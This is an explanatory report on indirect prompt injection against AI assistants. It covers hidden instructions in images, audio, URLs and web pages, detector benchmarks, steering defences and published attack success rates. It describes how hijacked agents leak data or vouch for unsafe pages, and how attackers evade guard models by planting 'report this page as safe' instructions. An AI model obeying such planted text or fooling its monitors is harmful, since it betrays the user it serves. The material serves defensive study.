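Companies use bug bounties to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and scope rules determine which reports qualify. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, a 2026 programme for AI-specific risks, covers some indirect injection. OpenAI accepts attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the problem must also be capable of causing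 material harm and have a clear remedy.

A picture that reliably made an agent email Ruth's calendar to a stranger would seem to qualify, but not one that made an isolated chatbot recommend a bogus plant clinic, at least under the injection rules, because no agent acts and no private data leaves. The 50% threshold also excludes attacks that could be worthwhile for a criminal. A picture that works one time in five is tedious for a company to reproduce, but an attacker can show it to thousands of people.

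Perplexity made the companies' case well in its reply to LayerX. Nobody had run code on its servers, got into an account or bypassed a control. The user had read bad advice and decided to follow it, as people can on any website. A company cannot correct a customer's judgement. If language models will always be open to some injection, as David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks likely, researchers could also submit endless variations on one known weakness. A programme that paid for each would have less time for flaws that engineers can fix. A company can also take a report seriously without paying for it. xAI, for instance, directed LayerX to a separate address for problems with its models.

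LayerX replies that the assistant adds a second opinion, which an ordinary website lacks. In its scenario, a user who is already suspicious asks the assistant whether the page is safe. The attacker gets the assistant to say that it is, so checking gives the user a reason to go ahead. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) accepts that the attack depends heavily on social engineering, but argues that this is a poor reason to dismiss it because such tactics work so well.

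This answers Perplexity's comparison well. A person who reads bad advice on a website can still check it elsewhere, but here the person was using the assistant to check it. However, LayerX did not measure how many people would run the command, and it sells browser security, so it has an interest in the gap it describes. Its finding is strongest as a criticism of overconfidence, since an assistant that has seen only a page's code could say so instead of declaring the page safe.

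The companies' argument is weaker in the case of ChatGPhish. OpenAI can't choose what a hostile page contains, but it decides whether its chat window turns a stranger's address into a live link or loads a stranger's image. Ruth has no say in that, and the image loads before she makes any decision an attacker could influence. A false sentence in plain text may do as much harm, but it is much harder to name a setting that the company should have changed.

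### Posters, warnings and sidebars

Suppose Ruth photographs a poster about blight at her allotment, and the small print includes an instruction to AI assistants. No website is involved, and her own phone made the file. A service that trusted camera photographs more than downloads would let the instruction through. The attack still fits the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, because an outsider supplied the content and an innocent user gave it to the chatbot. The attacker would probably have to use readable text, since a computed perturbation would have to survive printing, the light and the camera angle.

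Ruth may ask the assistant to help her follow the poster's advice on spraying. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets a user give authority to instructions in an image, but her request does not mean she agrees to every sentence on the poster. The assistant has to work out which instructions she meant, and it cannot tell from their source, because all of them came from the same photograph.

Suppose the chatbot warns Ruth that a downloaded chart may contain hidden instructions, and she continues anyway. That doesn't make her responsible for the risk, because she agreed to have the chart read, not obeyed, and she has no way to inspect its pixels. The warning also doesn't remove the hidden instructions. OpenAI's January post acknowledges that frequent warnings and false alarms can train people to click through without thinking. OpenAI's warning about unverified links is more useful because it shows the address,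 which Ruth can check, and explains that the address may contain information from the conversation.

A company has even less of an excuse when its permission prompt is vague. The Hacker News describes an attack on AI coding tools called TrustFall, in which a developer opens a hostile project and accepts a general prompt about trusting the folder. That single keypress can start the attacker's program with all the developer's privileges, even though the prompt does not describe this.

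A sidebar that reads every page as soon as it opens is different again, because Ruth never submits anything. A stranger's content can reach the sidebar even if it can't click or send messages. The attack can even come through a genuine site. Belshaw, in *You'll not catch me using an 'AI browser' any time soon*, quotes press coverage of HashJack, an attack that the company Cato disclosed, which puts instructions after the # symbol in a web address. Browsers normally use that part to find a place on the page and don't send it to the site, so the site's own defences can't inspect it. The assistants in Edge, Chrome and Comet processed the instructions when a user asked about the page.

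An attacker could therefore send Ruth a link to the real gardening society without breaking into its website. According to Belshaw, Google regarded this as "expected behaviour". That may accurately describe how the software works, but it is hard to blame Ruth for bringing in the payload when she only opened a trustworthy page and asked about it. If the sidebar then showed her an instruction to run a command, she would still have to decide whether to follow it, and Perplexity's objection would apply to that decision.

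## Defences inside the assistant

The company that runs the assistant controls most of what happens between Ruth's upload and the answer she gets, though it can't decide for her whether to believe that answer. Its software can limit or alter the file and check it for planted instructions before the model processes it. The company can also train the model to ignore such instructions, and restrict what an answer may contain or what actions it may trigger.

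### Preparing the file

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads to defend against the image scaling attack. This is more reliable than searching for the safest shrinking algorithm, because the attack isn't limited to the three common algorithms. For services that still shrink pictures, Trail of Bits recommends a preview, but this would not reveal a faint perturbation, and Ruth might overlook one line of text among many tiny labels.

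A transcript is the nearest thing to a preview of a recording, but Ruth would have to read all of it to find a planted sentence. Separate transcription software might not react at all to a perturbation computed for a different model.

A service can also try to destroy hidden content by compressing the file or adding noise. Chen and colleagues' one-line images often survived compression. *ARGUS*, a December 2025 paper on defending models against planted instructions, measured the effect of noise on small open models. (It is unrelated to the ad-review model of the same name.) When a written instruction was attached to a picture, noise cut the attack's success rate from 25.1% to 7.6%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 49.6% to 46.8%. Noise stopped spoken instructions completely, but it lowered accuracy on clean recordings from 65.7% to 41.0%.

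The researchers also used an image-editing model to erase the planted text. This stopped every attack on pictures and barely affected clean pictures, but it took almost 13 seconds per picture and more than nine minutes per video. On Ruth's chart, the model would also have to distinguish a planted instruction from real advice such as "remove affected leaves".

### Looking for planted instructions

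Another defence is to have a detector examine the file first. *WAInjectBench* tested image detectors on 2,022 malicious and 948 benign images, most of them screenshots of web pages. The simplest detector used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to check whether an image contained a planted instruction. The table compares it with a combination of five detectors that flagged an image if any one of them did.

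| Type of image | Number | GPT-4o | Five detectors combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot with hostile posts or comments | 84 | 92.9% | 100% |
| Screenshot with hostile pop-ups, emails or messages | 145 | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Screenshot with other hostile pop-ups | 216 | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| Screenshot with instructions blended into the page | 496 | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| Picture file with a perturbation | 298 | 3.0% | 28.9% |
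| Screenshot containing such a picture | 283 | 0% | 12.0% |
| Screenshot with a perturbation across the page | 500 | 0% | 12.8% |
| Benign images wrongly flagged | 948 | 0.2% | 13.8% |

The detectors found most attacks that used readable text or visible changes, but missed most perturbations. JailGuard, one of the five detectors, makes altered copies of an image and raises an alarm if the model's answers about them disagree. It flagged 6.8% of the hostile images and 4.5% of the harmless ones, so an alarm was only weak evidence that an image was hostile. LLaVA, used as a detector in the same way as GPT-4o, never raised an alarm.

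Training an image detector on one attack sometimes helped it find others, but also produced more false alarms. One detector trained on screenshots with perturbed pictures flagged 20% of harmless screenshots.

The researchers tested an adapted attack only on the text detectors. They rewrote hostile comments to remove explicit orders, and the detection rate of one of the better text detectors fell from 70% to 36%. They did not optimise any attack against the image detectors, so the table may overstate how well those detectors work.

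Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, built a faster detector and tested it on similar data, with the same 948 benign images and 2,185 malicious ones. It looks for two signs. The first is unusually little variation in fine detail:

variation = average(g²) − (average g)²

Here g is how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. Ordinary web pages mix text, photographs and blank areas, so g varies a lot. The other sign is text that asks for a click or a password, offers a link, or is meant to override the user's request. SnapGuard extracts the text twice, the second time with near-white areas inverted so that faint letters stand out.

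SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks, averaged over eight types, and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless picture files and 14% of harmless screenshots. Its F1 score, which rewards catching attacks and penalises false alarms, was 0.75 against GPT-4o's 0.71, and it took 1.81 seconds per image against GPT-4o's 14.5. It detected 75% of perturbed picture files but only 13% of screenshots that contained them. Du and colleagues checked that it still worked with random noise in the images, but that is a much easier test than an attacker who knows what the detector looks for. A payload that merely praised a plant clinic might also contain none of the phrases SnapGuard searches for.

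Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, trained two small models to guard web agents. Each model receives the page's code, a screenshot and the user's task, and runs alongside the agent without slowing it down. The training data had about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless. Both models caught every attack in four outside collections. These attacks used written instructions, on the screen or in the code, and did not include the perturbations that defeated most of the detectors in *WAInjectBench*.

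In ordinary use, WARD raised false alarms on about 0.25% of 7,605 steps by a web agent. General-purpose models can raise far more. On WARD's test set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97.4% of attacks but, judging by its published scores, also flagged about one in six harmless examples.

Cao and colleagues did test the guards against attackers that adapt. An attacker can add instructions to a page telling the guard to report that the page is safe. When both the code and the screenshot contained such instructions, the larger model's detection rate for hostile pop-ups fell to 28%. After further training on this kind of attack, it caught all of them. An attacking model that learned from its failures and had up to ten tries per case then got past the guards in roughly 3 to 6% of cases.

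### When nearly every upload is harmless

The value of an alarm depends heavily on the base rate, the share of uploads that are hostile. In an invented example, a chatbot service receives a million pictures a day, and ten of them are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of hostile pictures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

hostile pictures caught = 10 × 0.90 = 9

harmless pictures flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

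Only one alarm in about 1,100 is real. The next table keeps the million uploads and ten hostile pictures but adds published detection rates.

| Detector | Hostile caught | Harmless flagged | Alarms for each real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example (90% and 1%) | 9 | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| SnapGuard, perturbed picture files (75% and 4%) | 7.5 | 40,000 | 5,300 |
| Five detectors in *WAInjectBench*, perturbed picture files (28.9% and 4.4%) | 2.9 | 44,200 | 15,300 |
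| WARD, web pages (100% and 0.25%) | 10 | 2,500 | 250 |

The WARD row is the least certain guide to uploads, because its rates come from web pages with written attacks. GPT-4o flagged none of the 226 harmless picture files in *WAInjectBench*, but a sample that small cannot rule out an actual false-alarm rate of about 1.3%, which would mean 13,000 harmless pictures wrongly flagged a day.

False alarms also add up when a detector examines a page piece by piece. One combination of text detectors in *WAInjectBench* wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and similar posts. The pages had 6.717 of these on average, so if the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm somewhere on a page is

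1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 15.5%

A service could send flagged pictures to a second detector. If it had the same invented rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about eight hostile pictures and 100 harmless ones would still be flagged. This estimate is optimistic because both detectors may well misclassify the same pictures. Requiring detectors to agree can also discard most of the correct alarms. When *WAInjectBench* counted an image as hostile only if most of the five detectors flagged it, there were no false alarms, but the detection rate was 1.2%.

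The right response to an alarm therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Refusing 10,000 harmless pictures a day would drive people away, while removing links from the answers about those pictures would be a smaller nuisance.

### Steering the model towards the user

A company can also make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction. The simplest way is to tell it to be careful. *ARGUS* found that a general warning cut the success rate of instructions in pictures from 25.1% to 10.7%, but raised it for recordings from 12.6% to 27.9%. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the picture made the image attack more successful. The researchers suspect that these warnings draw the model's attention to the planted instruction.

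Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted input apart from the rest of the prompt, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A developer can also train the model on examples in which it should follow the user instead of the planted instruction. In *ARGUS*, this training cut the success rate of attacks through pictures to 2.3%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 49.6% to 40.7%.

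The method that *ARGUS* proposes leaves the model's weights alone and changes its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces while the model works. The researchers gave models files with planted instructions. They recorded the activations once with the answer the user wanted and once with the answer the attacker wanted. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with almost perfect accuracy in most layers. The classifier also gives a direction, v, that points from following the user to following the attacker. Moving the activations the other way makes the model more likely to follow the user:

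steered activation = a − α·v

where a is the original activation and α sets the strength of the push. Too strong a push makes the model worse at everything, including the user's request. The researchers found several usable directions and searched for the mixture that did least harm to the answers. They apply a fixed push to the first token of the reply, and after that only as much as each token needs.

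The complete system has three stages:

1. A classifier in the early layers checks for a planted instruction. If it finds none, the model answers normally.
2. If it finds one, the system steers the middle layers as the model writes each token.
3. A last classifier checks whether the model is still following the attacker. If so, a refusal replaces the answer.

| | Pictures | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
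| Attack success, no defence | 25.1% | 28.2% | 12.6% |
| Attack success with ARGUS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| User's question answered correctly under attack, no defence | 30.9% | 25.4% | 45.6% |
| The same with ARGUS | 46.3% | 37.8% | 58.0% |
| Accuracy on clean files, with or without ARGUS | 49.6% | 37.6% | 65.7% |
| Extra time per file | 3 ms | 6 ms | 4 ms |

The defence barely affected ordinary use in these tests because its first stage rarely mistook a clean file for a hostile one. A false alarm would also do less harm than in a system that blocks the file, since the model would normally still answer. Without the last stage, the success rate for pictures was 4.3%.

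However, the attacks were easy to recognise. The researchers attached a block of black text on white to each picture, inserted a three-second clip of such text into each video, and added synthetic speech to each recording. The attacker did not know the model's weights and did not adapt to the defence, so the results are little evidence of how well the defence would work against a faint perturbation computed from those weights. Each test also had one user instruction and one planted instruction. Ruth's request to follow the advice on a poster would be a harder case.

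### What developers report

Developers of the leading models now publish figures for indirect injection, mostly from tests of agents. The table shows results from 2026, including some from tests by the security company Gray Swan.

| Model | Test | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
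| Muse Spark | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker, within 15 attempts | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 94.3% |

The first five figures from Gray Swan's benchmark and the browser test appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The GPT-5.6 result is from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the share of attacks that the model resisted, and the table gives the remainder. The last two rows are from iAfrica's *New Independent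 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two figures differ partly because OpenAI counts individual attempts, while Gray Swan counts an attacker as successful if any of 15 attempts works. Although Ruth uploads the chart only once, an attacker with an account on the same service could make many attempts before publishing it, so the single-attempt figure may understate her risk.

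Repeated attempts used to help attackers much more. On a strong set of attacks in late 2025, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The setting also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded within 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in one coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded at least once within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

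Anthropic tests coding, computer use and browser use separately against adaptive attackers, and has also run a live bug bounty. OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red through self-play, in which it improves by repeatedly attacking other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company needed it because its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests. GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. Those attacks imitate a user trying to override the developer's instructions, so that rate is less relevant to Ruth than the 3.77%.

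Opus 5's attack success rate of zero is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a rate of about 2% on similar ones. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that OpenAI thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved, which is compatible with a very low success rate for today's attacks.

None of these figures gives a separate rate for hostile images or recordings. OpenAI's indirect tests also deliver the hostile material through a tool, in a web page or an email for example, whereas Ruth's chart arrives as part of her own message. Training a model to resist hostile material in tool results may or may not protect it equally well against a picture from its user.

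### Restricting the answer

A provider can restrict links and remote images with ordinary code after the model writes its answer. This works even if the detector missed the payload and the model followed its instructions. The chat window can block images from unknown servers and show the full address of every link. Ruth would then see where the "treatment plan" link led, and her browser would not contact the attacker's server unless she clicked.

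Such rules are most useful when data can leak without any action by the user. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which indirect injection could take data in this way. A warning beside a link can't prevent that kind of attack. OpenAI's rule on automatically loading outside addresses is aimed at such leaks.

For assistants with tools, Trail of Bits considers secure design a stronger defence than anything done to the image. Text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. The application must enforce this because a hijacked model can't reliably identify which actions need confirmation. If Ruth's assistant tries to email her calendar to a stranger, the confirmation prompt should name the recipient and the data so that she can see the email is unrelated to her request.

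### Files that users submit themselves

Once Ruth has uploaded the chart, framing restrictions and advertisement review can no longer help, but size limits and previews still can because they apply to the file however it arrived. Steering can also help, provided the system treats the picture as third-party content even though it came in the user's message. Spotlighting requires the same assumption, and a service could apply it to every attachment.

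Detectors can also examine uploads, but they do best on screenshots of web pages with visible attacks. The 298 perturbed picture files in *WAInjectBench* are more like an uploaded doctored chart, and five detectors together found fewer than a third of them. SnapGuard scored higher on such files, at 75%, but the attackers had not designed them to evade it.

Confirmation prompts don't help in an isolated chatbot, because it takes no actions for the user to confirm. Restrictions on links and remote images limit what a hijacked answer can do in the chat window, but the answer could still include plain text telling Ruth that her tomatoes need a treatment that only one clinic sells.
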